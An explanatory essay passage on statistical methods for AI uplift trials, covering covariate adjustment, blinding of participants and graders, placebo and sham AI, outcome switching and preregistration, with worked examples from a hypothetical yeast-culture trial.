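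Freedman illustrated the bias with an invented trial of six people and three treatments. One person gets treatment A, one gets B and four get C. Every person's result would be exactly 1 point better with C than with B, but averaged over all 30 possible assignments, the regression estimates that C is about 0.3 points worse. Freedman's own table averages only half of these assignments, so its figures differ. A real trial should be larger, but the example shows that random assignment alone doesn't make a regression trustworthy.

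Lin replied that in large enough samples these problems are either minor or easy to fix. The main fix is to give each arm its own slope:

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cX* + *dT*(*X* − average *X*) + error

The new term lets the covariate's slope differ between the two arms by *d*. Subtracting the average of *X* keeps *b* as the average effect over everyone in the trial.

AI proficiency, meaning skill at prompting a system and judging its answers, needs a separate slope for each arm because it should help people in the AI arm but do little for controls who have no AI. In the study by Paskov and colleagues, the one interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for somebody who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

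Suppose each point on a proficiency scale adds 10 points to the outcome in the AI arm and nothing in the control arm. The arms are the same size, but by chance the AI arm averages 1 point more proficient. That puts it half a point above the overall average, so the raw gap in outcomes is 5 points too wide. A regression with one slope for both arms averages 10 and 0 to get a slope of 5. This is too low for the AI arm and too high for the control arm, but the errors cancel, so the regression subtracts the correct 5 points.

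Now suppose 80% of the participants are in the AI arm. That arm is 0.2 points above the overall average, so the raw gap is 2 points too wide. But because most of the data comes from the AI arm, the single slope is 8, and the regression subtracts 8 points. This leaves the gap 6 points too narrow, three times the original error. With separate slopes, the regression would subtract the correct 2 points.

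Lin found the same pattern in a simulation designed to make regression perform poorly. With 750 of 1,000 subjects in one arm, ordinary adjustment raised the standard error from 0.093 to 0.171, while fitting a separate slope for each arm cut it to 0.080. Where software gets the standard errors wrong, Lin recommended a "sandwich" estimator, which stays valid in large samples even if the regression equation is wrong. Bias in the student experiment was negligible, at roughly 0.0002 grade points. In 250,000 simulated draws using the students' data, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

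For most trials, Lin's reply is convincing. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) treats it as resolving Freedman's critique and as a special case of a wider family of methods. The FDA cites Lin when it tells companies that linear adjustment gives valid estimates of the average effect even when the equation is wrong. The approximations should be usable in a typical uplift study with equal arms and one or two covariates, because the median study in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110 people, not far below the 157 in the student experiment.

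Lin endorsed Freedman's advice to report the simple averages first. The difference between the two arms' averages is easy to check, and readers can see that nobody picked an equation to make the result look better.

### Too many covariates in a small trial

A regression with enough covariates will fit random noise and adjust the estimated effect for it. If *k* covariates predict nothing, including them multiplies the variance of that estimate by roughly (*N* − 3)/(*N* − *k* − 3), where *N* is the total number of participants. Ten useless covariates raise the variance by about 11% in a trial of 100 people but more than double it in a trial of 20. Fitting a separate slope for each treatment group adds to the problem because each covariate then needs two coefficients.

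Lin warns that the sandwich estimator can also come out much too low in small trials, which makes confidence intervals too narrow and false positives more common. The FDA asks companies to consult it if they want to use many covariates relative to the sample size, or a covariate with many levels. For example, a trial that recruits from ten universities needs nine covariates to adjust for university.

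In a trial of 20 participants, it is still worth adjusting for one good pre-test, but not for a long list of background questions. By the same formula, the pre-test only has to explain more than about 6% of the variance to make the result more precise.

### Why the choice has to come first

Choosing among even a few analyses can produce many extra false positives. Suppose an AI has no effect on the outcome, and a pre-test correlates 0.7 with that outcome. Researchers could reasonably compare raw scores, compare improvements since the pre-test, or run the regression. In a large trial, each analysis alone gives a false positive 5% of the time. If researchers run both the raw comparison and the regression and keep the lower p-value, the rate rises to about 8%. If they run all three and keep the lowest, it reaches about 10% (assuming scores are equally spread out on both tests).

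So a single covariate is enough to double the rate of false positives. With five, researchers can choose from 32 sets to adjust for, and they may also have several outcomes to pick from.

In a safety trial, a developer that hopes to find no effect may be tempted to run both analyses and keep the *higher* p-value. In the table's trial with 32 people per arm, a real effect of half a standard deviation and a pre-test that correlates 0.7 with the outcome, the regression has 80% power, but the raw comparison has only about 50%. The developer could report the raw comparison, which misses the effect more often but looks like the more modest choice.

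FDA guidance, which is not legally binding, says that before anyone sees results by arm, companies should specify in detail how they will adjust for starting differences. The agency's reviewers give more weight to that analysis than to any devised later. The guidance also accepts a primary analysis without adjustment, which is reasonable for drugs because lost precision mostly hurts the company. But for trials meant to detect danger, there is a good case for expecting developers to adjust for a strong predictor whenever they have one.

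The FDA also says that companies should generally adjust for any characteristic they used to stratify the randomization. An analysis that ignores stratification tends to overstate the standard error. The FDA calls this conservative, but in a safety trial it makes a real harm easier to miss.

TFD's reanalysis of METR's second developer study shows how a flexible choice can affect a result. The 12% speedup was for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. TFD chose that cut-off after some experimentation, because higher thresholds gave bigger differences, and said so. This is fine for exploring data, which was the stated purpose, but it probably exaggerates the contrast with the 6% overall speedup.

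Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested controlling for AI skill in post-hoc analysis. Researchers who measure proficiency before random assignment can just as easily commit to the adjustment then. *Principles and Guidelines* also calls for researchers to show how the result changes under other adjustments and to say which of these they planned. A result that holds under several reasonable adjustments is more convincing than one that depends on a single equation.

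### Covariates measured too late

The AI can't affect a test taken before participants are assigned to groups, but it can affect anything measured afterwards. Adjusting for a later measurement can therefore make a useless AI look harmful, or hide the harm from a dangerous one.

Suppose the AI in the yeast trial is useless. Each arm of 50 has 25 skilled people, of whom 15 succeed, and 25 others, of whom 5 succeed. Halfway through the day, the researchers ask everyone whether they feel confident. In the control arm, only the skilled people say yes. In the AI arm, everyone says yes because the chatbot has reassured them. Among the confident people, 15 of 25 in the control arm succeed (60%), compared with 20 of 50 in the AI arm (40%). A regression that adjusts for confidence will make it look as if the AI cut the success rate by 20 points, even though 20 people succeeded in each arm.

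The amount of AI use is an especially bad covariate. If the controls follow the rules, they use none, so the coefficient *b* compares them with a hypothetical member of the AI arm who never opened the system. If the benefit of a model rises in proportion to use, the regression will attribute all of it to use and estimate the effect of access as zero. Even the coefficient on use is hard to interpret, because the people who use AI most may also be the most motivated or the ones who are struggling.

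The FDA repeats an international guideline's warning against adjusting for covariates measured after randomization. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to time-stamp their baseline data, which lets outsiders check that it was collected beforehand. Under this rule, METR could adjust for the forecasts developers made before randomization, but not for their estimates after the study of how much AI had helped.

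AI proficiency is easy to measure at the wrong time. People in the AI arm get better at using AI during the trial, so a questionnaire at the end would partly measure the effect of the treatment. If proficiency is measured before random assignment, the coefficient *d* in Lin's equation also estimates how much uplift rises with skill. But according to *Principles and Guidelines*, testing for a difference like this takes about four times as many people as testing for an average effect, so few uplift studies will be large enough to estimate it well.

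### When adjusting changes the question

Many safety trials have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a participant completed a laboratory procedure. Researchers often analyse these outcomes with logistic regression, which reports an odds ratio, the odds of success in one arm divided by the odds in the other. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of a drug tested in a population where half the patients have a certain biomarker.

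| Patients | Success on drug | Success on placebo | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With biomarker | 80.0% | 33.3% | 46.7 points | 8.0 |
| Without biomarker | 25.0% | 4.0% | 21.0 points | 8.0 |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 18.7% | 33.8 points | 4.8 |

The odds ratio is 8.0 in both groups but 4.8 in the whole population, even though the arms are balanced and there is no confounding. This happens because odds don't rise in a straight line with probability. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds by 0.5, while going from 80% to 90% raises them by 5. Averaging two success rates and then taking the odds therefore gives a different answer from taking the odds within each group. Percentage-point differences don't have this problem, so the 33.8-point difference for the whole population is the average of the two groups' differences.

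Both odds ratios are correct. The 8.0 compares patients with the same biomarker status, while the 4.8 describes the effect on the population as a whole. Two uplift studies with identical data could report odds ratios of 8.0 and 4.8 just because one adjusted for having a biology degree. A reader might mistakenly think the AI models differed, or that the adjustment had corrected an imbalance.

The FDA tells companies to specify in advance which effect they want to estimate. It also describes a way to estimate the population effect while keeping the precision that covariates provide. Researchers fit the logistic regression, then use it to predict every participant's chance of success with and without the treatment, whichever arm they were in. They average each set of predictions and compare the two averages. Freedman, despite general doubts about regression, also noted that the predicted probabilities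 could give a sound estimate. Uplift researchers can report the result in percentage points, which is the easiest form to use in a release decision.

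## Who can be blinded when participants can see the AI?

Blinding keeps some or all of the people involved in a trial from knowing who got the treatment, so that this knowledge doesn't affect how participants behave, how staff treat them or how graders score them. Covariate adjustment can't correct for these effects because it only deals with differences between people that exist before the trial starts. In drug trials, the control arm usually gets a placebo, a pill that looks like the drug but has no active ingredient. People in an AI trial can normally see whether they have the AI, but the people who grade their work and analyse the data often don't need to know who had it.

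*Planning a clinical research study*, a guide for medical researchers, lists what can go wrong when people in each role know which group participants were assigned to. Most of these problems can also occur in AI trials.

| Who knows the arms | What they may do | Can an AI trial blind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Try harder or give up, look for the treatment elsewhere, drop out, rate themselves differently | Rarely, if the control arm has no AI |
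| Staff | Encourage or help one arm more | Sometimes |
| Outcome assessors | Score borderline work more kindly in one arm | Usually, unless the work reveals the arm |
| Analysts | Choose the analysis that gives the result they expect | Almost always |

The term "double-blind" doesn't specify which of these roles a trial blinded. One research team could use it after blinding participants and staff, and another after blinding graders and analysts. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore asks AI researchers to report blinding separately for each role and to say plainly when it was impossible.

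Analysts are the easiest to blind. Someone outside the analysis can label the arms A and B and reveal which is which only when the analysis code is final. That person also has to withhold columns that would reveal the arm, such as the number of messages each participant sent to the AI. Staff are harder to blind because a supervisor walking around a laboratory can see a chatbot on a participant's screen. Researchers can at least give supervisors a script for answering questions, so that both arms get the same help.

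### How much does blinding matter in medicine?

The most direct way to measure an assessor's bias is to have two assessors judge the same patient when only one of them knows which arm the patient is in. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials that did this, with 4,391 patients and yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a wound had healed. Assessors who knew the arm exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36% on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

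Unblinded assessors biased the results by misjudging only a small share of patients. They agreed with blinded assessors on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors were lenient towards all patients, but more so towards treated ones, recording 35% fewer treatment failures than blinded assessors in the treatment arms and 18% fewer in the control arms.

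The yeast trial shows how a few grading errors can matter. Suppose the AI doesn't help, and 12 of the 50 cultures in each arm meet the standard. If a grader who expects the AI to help wrongly passes three borderline cultures in the AI arm, 15 cultures pass in that arm and 12 in the other, and the odds ratio rises from 1 to about 1.4.

Many uplift studies score work on a scale instead. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials of this kind, with 2,854 patients. Assessors' knowledge of the arm inflated the measured effect by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% in relative terms, with a wide interval of 14% to 230% for the relative figure. A bias of 0.23 is nearly half the effect that the sample sizes in the previous section's table were chosen to detect.

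A larger study, MetaBLIND, found no such pattern. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues analysed 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the results of trials that had blinded a given role with those of trials that hadn't, or whose blinding was unclear. They expressed the comparison as a ratio, where a value below 1 means the trials without blinding reported bigger benefits.

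| Role without blinding | Outcome | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | 0.98 | 0.69 to 1.39 |
| Healthcare providers | Providers' decisions, such as readmission | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Healthcare providers | Judged by blinded patients or observers | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.45 |
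| Assessors | Subjective judgements | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

None of these averages clearly differs from 1. This surprised Moustgaard and colleagues, who still advised researchers to keep blinding where they can, at least until somebody repeats the study.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. In the same units, the 2012 review's interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96, so an average exaggeration of between 4% and 14% fits both. The trials in the assessor studies were also unusual, since 15 of the 21 tested surgery or another procedure and most had highly subjective outcomes. Bias could be large in such trials and small in most others.

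MetaBLIND also compares different trials, which may differ in more than blinding. Suppose a strictly run, blinded trial finds that a treatment doubles the odds of recovery. An unblinded trial tests the same treatment in ordinary clinics, where patients often skip doses and the true odds ratio is only 1.6. If its assessors exaggerate the odds ratio by 25%, they will report 2.0, and a comparison of the two trials will show no bias. Moustgaard and colleagues thought that other flaws in unblinded trials would more often make the bias look larger, but they couldn't rule this out. Some supposedly blinded assessors may also have worked out which treatment patients received, which would make the two groups of trials look more alike.

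Later reviews mostly favour blinding assessors. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled comparisons made within 83 trials and found a ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) estimated the ratio at 0.69 for subjective outcomes and rated the evidence as high-certainty, but called the effect of blinding staff and analysts uncertain. The size of assessor bias is still in doubt, but comparisons within trials are the better evidence that it exists, because blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Blinding graders also takes few resources, so even a bias at the low end of these estimates would justify it.

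Blinding assessors protects against bias both for and against the treatment. In medicine, assessors usually hope that the treatment works. A grader employed by an AI developer may instead hope that the model doesn't help people do something dangerous, and so mark down borderline work in the AI arm.

### Participants know when they have a chatbot

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that blinding participants is often infeasible, because using an LLM means talking to it throughout the task. Psychotherapy trials have the same difficulty. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, add that researchers may strengthen people's expectations by describing the system as new in their instructions.

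Medical evidence suggests that the bias from knowing the treatment is most serious when participants rate themselves. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomly split patients into blinded and unblinded groups. Patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations, although most of the trials were of complementary or alternative medicine. An uplift study that asks people how much the AI helped could have the same bias. Their answers can also be far from the measured result, as when developers in METR's study wrongly believed that AI had sped them up.

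Unblinded participants can also affect objective outcomes, by putting in more or less effort or by dropping out. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, control patients drop out more often than treated patients when people know their arm, but this difference is uncommon in well-designed trials that blind participants. People who joined a study hoping to use a new AI could easily drop out if they were assigned to the control group.

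### People who only think they have AI

Several experiments have isolated the effect of expectations by telling people that an AI was helping them when there was no AI. Kosch and colleagues asked 369 people to solve word puzzles online. They told one group that an AI was using their webcam to adapt the difficulty to them, and another that the software was adapting it based on their mistakes. A control group expected no help. Everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty. People who believed they had AI support expected to do better, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

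In a second experiment, 100 people did the puzzles both with and without the supposed AI. They rated their performance higher with it, but again there was no significant difference in errors. Kosch and colleagues found that people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. Optimism may have helped them, or they may have expected to do well because they were already good at puzzles.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower people's expectations of an AI. They attached electrodes to participants' fingers and claimed that the AI would use the readings to adjust the pace of a task. In each of 400 trials, participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two letters it was. The researchers said the AI was on for half of the trials. They told one group that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and the other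 that it was unreliable, worsened performance and increased stress.

The researchers tested 66 people and analysed 64. Even those who had heard that the AI would harm their performance expected to do better with it. Both groups did somewhat better when they thought the AI was on, and a statistical model of their decisions suggested that they took in information faster. An online replication with 95 people confirmed that the negative description didn't lower expectations, but the evidence for better performance comes only from the laboratory experiment.

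More recently, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested people with a computer mouse that supposedly had AI support. The AI label made them expect to do better, but did not change their measured performance or how they rated the mouse afterwards. The paper describes the earlier evidence for effects on objective performance as inconsistent and often absent.

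Expecting help from AI therefore seems to change people's beliefs about their performance much more reliably than it changes the performance itself. This is somewhat reassuring for uplift studies with objective outcomes, but the letter task took only about 17 minutes, so participants had little time to get discouraged. In a laboratory trial that lasts for weeks, participants who believe the AI makes success possible may be more likely than controls to try again after a failed attempt, which none of these experiments tested.

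### Sham AI, weaker AI and unnamed models

Surgeons have found ways to blind trials of treatments that seem impossible to hide. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes a trial in which the surgeon inserted a catheter and then handed over to a technician, who either delivered the treatment through it or did nothing, so even the surgeon didn't know which patients had received the treatment.

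Sham AI is convincing when the supposed system works in the background, as in the puzzle and letter experiments. A sham chatbot is much harder to make convincing, because people would notice within minutes if it couldn't answer questions. If it gave plausible but useless answers, it might waste the controls' time or mislead them, which would make the real AI look more helpful than it is. Researchers have rarely tried placebo controls even for simpler software. Kosch and colleagues searched the literature and found only four studies in human-computer interaction that used one.

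*Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control group an interface with the same layout but with the AI features turned off. This keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of a better search box or a clearer screen for an effect of the AI. It doesn't blind anyone, because people in the control group can see that no AI is responding to them.

Giving the control arm a weaker AI works better, because everyone then has a chatbot and some reason to expect help, and researchers can hide which model each person got. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 could be blinded this way. Both models would need the same interface, a neutral name, instructions not to identify themselves and similar response times. One person, like the technician in the surgical trial, could set up the accounts so that the staff who deal with participants don't know who is in which arm either. Experienced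 users might still recognise a model by its style or refusals. Measuring uplift over no AI would require a third arm without AI, which researchers couldn't blind.

When participants can't be blinded, researchers can measure their expectations instead. Kloft and colleagues asked people whether they thought they would do better with the AI, how much faster or slower they would be, and how many of 200 answers they would get right with it and without it. The difference between the last two numbers is the expected benefit, which researchers can compare with the measured benefit.

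If researchers ask these questions before random assignment, they can use the answers as a covariate and check whether people who expected more from AI gained more. Even if they did, this wouldn't prove that expectation caused the gain, since those people may also be better at using AI. Answers given after people learn their arm are not useful as a covariate, but they show how much expectations differed between arms.

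### When the writing gives the arm away

Graders of written work can often guess who used an LLM. Chatbots tend to produce fluent, orderly text with headings and lists, and people who copy from them hand in work with the same features. A grader who reads 50 experimental plans may notice that half of them have nearly the same layout.

A grader who recognises AI writing could be biased for or against it. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated AI-generated art lower when it was labelled AI-made than when it was labelled human-made. In a safety trial, a grader with a similar bias against AI text would score AI-assisted work too low and hide some of the uplift.

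*Principles and Guidelines* tells researchers to remove metadata, put the submissions in random order and use graders who have no other part in the study. Removing metadata gets rid of names, timestamps and file properties that could identify the arm, but it doesn't change the writing itself. Random order means that if graders become tired or stricter during the day, both arms are affected equally.

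Researchers can reduce the differences in style by having everyone fill in the same form with short answers, and by scoring specific points, such as whether a plan gives the right temperature, instead of overall quality. They could also have an editor or a language model rewrite every submission in one plain style, but the rewriting could correct mistakes or drop details, so someone would have to check some of the rewrites against the originals. Physical results, such as a yeast culture, avoid the problem because they contain no writing. A courier can pass samples to assessors without revealing which arm they came from, as in Active Site's laboratory trial.

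Style can also distort scores when the grader doesn't know who used AI. A polished but wrong answer may get more credit than a clumsy one with the same mistake. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length alone. Blinding can't prevent this, but a scoring guide that rewards only correct content can help.

Agreement between graders also doesn't show that they are unbiased. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for a minimum level of agreement, which helps catch careless or inconsistent marking. But two graders who both favour fluent text will agree, and the assessors in the 2012 medical review agreed on most patients even though one of each pair was biased.

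Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking graders to guess each submission's arm after they have locked in its score. With two arms of equal size and no clues, a grader should be right about half the time. Guessing at least 65 out of 100 correctly would happen by luck less than once in 500 attempts.

Graders can often guess the arm correctly even when the blinding has worked, because the result itself is a clue. In the original yeast trial, 20 of 50 people succeeded with AI and 12 of 50 without it. A grader who guesses "AI" for every success and "control" for every failure would be right 58 times out of 100 from the result alone. If the success rates were 70% and 20%, the same rule would be right 75 times. Comparing guesses among submissions with the same score is more informative. A grader who relies only on quality can't tell the arms apart in that group, so if the grader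 still says "AI" more often for the AI arm, something other than quality is revealing the arm. Asking graders to explain their guesses may help identify it.

### Is expectation a bias or part of the effect?

Kosch and colleagues hold, as is standard in drug testing, that a treatment works only if it brings more improvement than expectations alone would. On this view, an uplift study that doesn't control for expectations can't show how much the AI itself contributed. The 2026 mouse study likewise calls for designs that separate real benefits from expected ones.

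The opposing view is that blinding participants would remove part of the effect that a government or developer needs to know about. People outside a study also know when they are using AI, and if confidence in the system makes them attempt harder tasks or keep going for longer, that is one way AI changes what they do. Medicine has a similar debate over whether to run tightly controlled, blinded trials or unblinded ones that resemble ordinary care.

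Paskov and colleagues treat this as a choice about how to interpret a result, and the right choice depends on the claim. Suppose researchers randomly assign novices to a new or an old model, and separately choose at random which model to *tell* them they have. The invented success rates below show which rates researchers would use for each claim.

| | Told it is the new model | Told it is the old model |
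|---|---|---|
| Uses the new model | 50% | 44% |
| Uses the old model | 36% | 30% |

To measure the models' capabilities, researchers should compare people who were told the same thing. The new model raises the success rate by 14 points in either column, and the extra 6 points that come from the name are a bias. To predict what will happen if the developer releases the new model, researchers should compare the top left with the bottom right, a difference of 20 points, because real users will know what they are using. A trial that names the models would measure only the 20-point difference, and one that hides the names would measure something close to the 14-point difference. Running all four groups requires more people and involves deceiving half of them, so researchers would need ethical approval and would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

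Anyone deciding whether to release a dangerous capability should count the 6 points even if they are a placebo effect. Someone who succeeds in making a weapon because a famous model gave them the confidence to persist is as dangerous as someone who succeeds because of its technical advice. But the participants' expectations have to resemble those of real users. Volunteers who have just heard a researcher praise an advanced new system may expect more than the public does, and the public's expectations may be quite different a year later.

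Disappointment in the control arm biases the result under either claim. Suppose novices without AI would normally succeed 24% of the time, but only 20% succeed when they know other participants have an AI. If 40% of the AI arm succeeds, the trial will report an uplift of 20 percentage points, 4 of which come from the controls' discouragement. People who worked without the model before its release had no such reason to give up. Researchers can reduce this bias by promising the control arm access to the AI after the trial or, if an ethics board agrees, by not telling controls what the other arm has until they finish.

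## What is outcome switching, how common is it, and does registration prevent it?

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the planned ones, or changing how the planned outcomes are ranked or defined, without saying so. It can make a useless AI look helpful or a dangerous one look harmless, even if every number in the paper is correct. Random assignment and blinding help researchers collect fair data, but they don't prevent outcome switching, because researchers still choose which results to report.

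In the yeast trial, the planned primary outcome was whether a culture met the standard within a day. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes the forms that outcome switching takes in medicine. All the forms listed below could happen in the yeast trial.

| Change | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|
| Dropping an outcome | Leave out how many cultures met the standard |
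| Adding one | Report an unplanned main result, such as the number of contaminated dishes |
| Demoting one | Report the success rate as a minor result |
| Promoting one | Turn time spent, a minor outcome in the plan, into the main result |
| Changing the timing | Count successes after 12 hours instead of a day |
| Changing the threshold | Count any visible growth as a success |
| Changing the summary | Compare average cell counts instead of success rates |

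Changes in timing or threshold are easy to miss because the outcome's name can stay the same. The planned outcome, with 20 successes against 12, gave a p-value of about 0.09. Suppose 11 cultures in the AI arm and 3 in the control arm were ready within 12 hours. Counting only those gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the researchers could report a significant uplift. Now suppose 31 cultures in the AI arm and 25 in the control arm showed some visible growth by the end of the day. Counting those gives a p-value of about 0.23, so a developer could report that the AI made no significant difference.

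Real trials can be just as sensitive to definitions. Prieto and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one medical trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 (a large benefit) to 0.94 (almost none), and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis showed that the original researchers could have picked a convenient definition, not that they did.

Researchers may change their plan because they discover halfway through that an instrument is faulty or that participants misunderstood a question, so a difference between the plan and the paper isn't proof of bias. The change is a problem if they made it because of the results, and readers can't judge whether they did if the researchers don't mention the change.

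### The odds of a lucky result

An uplift study can easily produce ten outcomes, such as success, speed, number of errors, steps completed and several graders' scores. Suppose the AI affects none of them and the outcomes are independent. Each has a 95% chance of correctly coming out as not significant, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. With *k* outcomes, the formula is:

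chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^*k*

This gives 23% for five outcomes and 64% for 20. The chance is lower in a real trial because outcomes are usually correlated. For example, people who make fewer errors also tend to finish more steps. If every pair of the ten outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 29%, still nearly six times the 5% that readers expect.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. If researchers test ten outcomes and count only p-values below 0.005 as significant, the chance of at least one false positive falls back to about 5%. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends 0.005 for any new claim about the effects of AI, partly because early studies can set precedents for the field.

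But a stricter threshold makes cherry-picking easier when researchers hope to find no effect, because real effects are then more likely to miss significance. Suppose an AI really does help, and a trial has 80% power to detect the benefit on each of three independent outcomes. The chance that at least one outcome misses significance is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so a developer that wants to report no significant uplift has about an even chance of finding an outcome that lets it. Naming one primary outcome in advance guards against cherry-picking both significant and nonsignificant results.

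### What a useful registration fixes

To make switching visible, researchers have to register at least the primary outcome, the estimand, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the main analysis.

The primary outcome needs a threshold, a time and a method of measurement. Specifying that "the culture meets the standard 24 hours after the start, as judged by a blinded grader" would rule out almost every change in the table above, all of which "laboratory performance" would allow. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to choose a single primary outcome, or a composite with weights justified in advance, that suits the decision about deployment, and to record how large an effect would matter in practice. A developer that did this could answer the question Zvi Mowshowitz asked about Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2, which was what result would have changed it.

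An estimand is an exact statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. It specifies the population, the treatments, the outcome, how to compare the arms, and how to handle events such as dropping out. For the yeast trial, it could be the difference in success rates between beginners with access to a particular version of the AI and beginners with only the internet. Everyone who quits would count as a failure, and people in the AI arm would be included whether or not they used the system.

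The rule for counting people who quit can change the result considerably. Suppose 5 people in the AI arm and 15 in the control arm quit. If the researchers count them as failures, the success rates are 20 of 50 (40%) and 12 of 50 (24%), a gap of 16 percentage points. If they leave them out, the rates are 20 of 45 (44%) and 12 of 35 (34%), and the gap falls to 10 points. Leaving them out also loses the protection of random assignment. Without a registered estimand, the researchers could calculate both figures and publish the one they preferred.

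Researchers who haven't fixed the sample size can keep testing until a result looks significant by chance. If they check the results of a useless AI after every 20 participants, up to 100, and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, they will get a false positive about 14% of the time. Some statistical methods allow early checks without this problem, but researchers have to choose one before they start.

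Registrations for AI studies need extra details. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for experiments in which AI systems replace human participants. It covers the exact model version, the full text of prompts, the settings, and what to do when a model refuses to answer. If a language model grades the answers, researchers also register the grading prompt and the grader's version.

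Most of these items would be useful in uplift studies too. Repeating a trial with people is expensive, but re-grading saved work with a language model costs very little. Researchers could try several grading prompts in an afternoon and keep the one that gives the result they want.

### Analysis plans and registered reports

A registration may be only a page or two long, while a *statistical analysis plan* sets out every planned analysis in detail, including the regression equation, the covariates and the method for handling missing data. Researchers often write the plan after registering the study, which is fine as long as they finish it before anyone sees results by arm. If the two documents name different primary outcomes, readers should treat that as a change and look for an explanation.

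Many medical researchers don't publish their analysis plans. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022) could find analysis plans for only 32 of 101 colorectal cancer trials, and protocols for 34 (*Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*).

In a *registered report*, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before data collection and commits to publishing the study whatever the result, if the researchers follow the plan. This removes much of the reason to switch outcomes, because a null result gets published too. Reviewers can also catch a badly chosen outcome in time to fix it. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, noted that more than 300 journals offered registered reports, none of them in human-computer interaction. For AI studies, the drawback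 is the delay. If the review takes six months, the provider may have replaced the model before the study starts.

### Choosing a registry

Uplift studies have no registry of their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, points researchers to registries from economics and psychology and to guidance from clinical trials. *Apéritif* (Pang, Reinecke and Just, 2022) compared the forms on two general-purpose registries, the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted.

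| Registry | Made for | What researchers enter |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Health studies | A structured record that includes the primary outcome, with a public history of changes |
| OSF | Any field | One of nine templates or a document of their own; the standard template covers randomization, blinding, stopping rules and missing data |
| AsPredicted | Any field | Answers to nine short questions, which become a time-stamped PDF |
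| AEA RCT Registry | Randomized trials in economics and other social sciences | The design and, if they wish, a full analysis plan |

ClinicalTrials.gov is mainly for health research, and most uplift studies aren't about health. OSF's standard template is probably the best fit for most of them, because it includes questions about several safeguards that AI researchers tend to overlook. AsPredicted is quicker to complete and covers the outcome, exclusions, sample size and main analysis, but it has no separate questions about blinding or missing data. Specific answers matter more than the choice of registry, since any of these registries would accept a vague description of the outcome.

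Some safety trials involve details that researchers shouldn't publish, such as which steps of a dangerous procedure they tested. OSF and AsPredicted let researchers keep a registration private at first, so a developer could register the full plan before the trial and release a redacted copy with the results. But Pang and colleagues cite a warning that researchers could use this privacy to file several registrations for one study and reveal only the one that matches the results. An outside body that held all of a developer's registrations could check for this.

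### How often medical trials switch outcomes

In *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) reviewed 27 studies that had compared medical trials' registry entries with their published reports. In the median study, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of trials. The middle half of the studies found rates between 17% and 45%. The lowest rate was 0%, in a study of 66 trials, and the highest was 100%, in a study that examined only one trial. Every form of switching was common, but the most frequent overall was adding a new primary outcome, which occurred in 13% of trials in the studies that gave details.

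Among the studies that looked at outcomes registered before the trial began, the median was higher, at 41%. One likely reason is that researchers who register late already know what they will report, so their registration matches their paper.

A later survey, *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), randomly sampled trials from all areas of medicine and found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials (33.4%) published between 2011 and 2015. More recent counts in single specialties are somewhat lower. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found changes in 76 of 285 trials in journals on digestive and liver disease (26.7%), most often in when the outcome was measured. Pellat and colleagues found changes in 23 of their 101 cancer trials, and none of the 23 papers mentioned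 the change.

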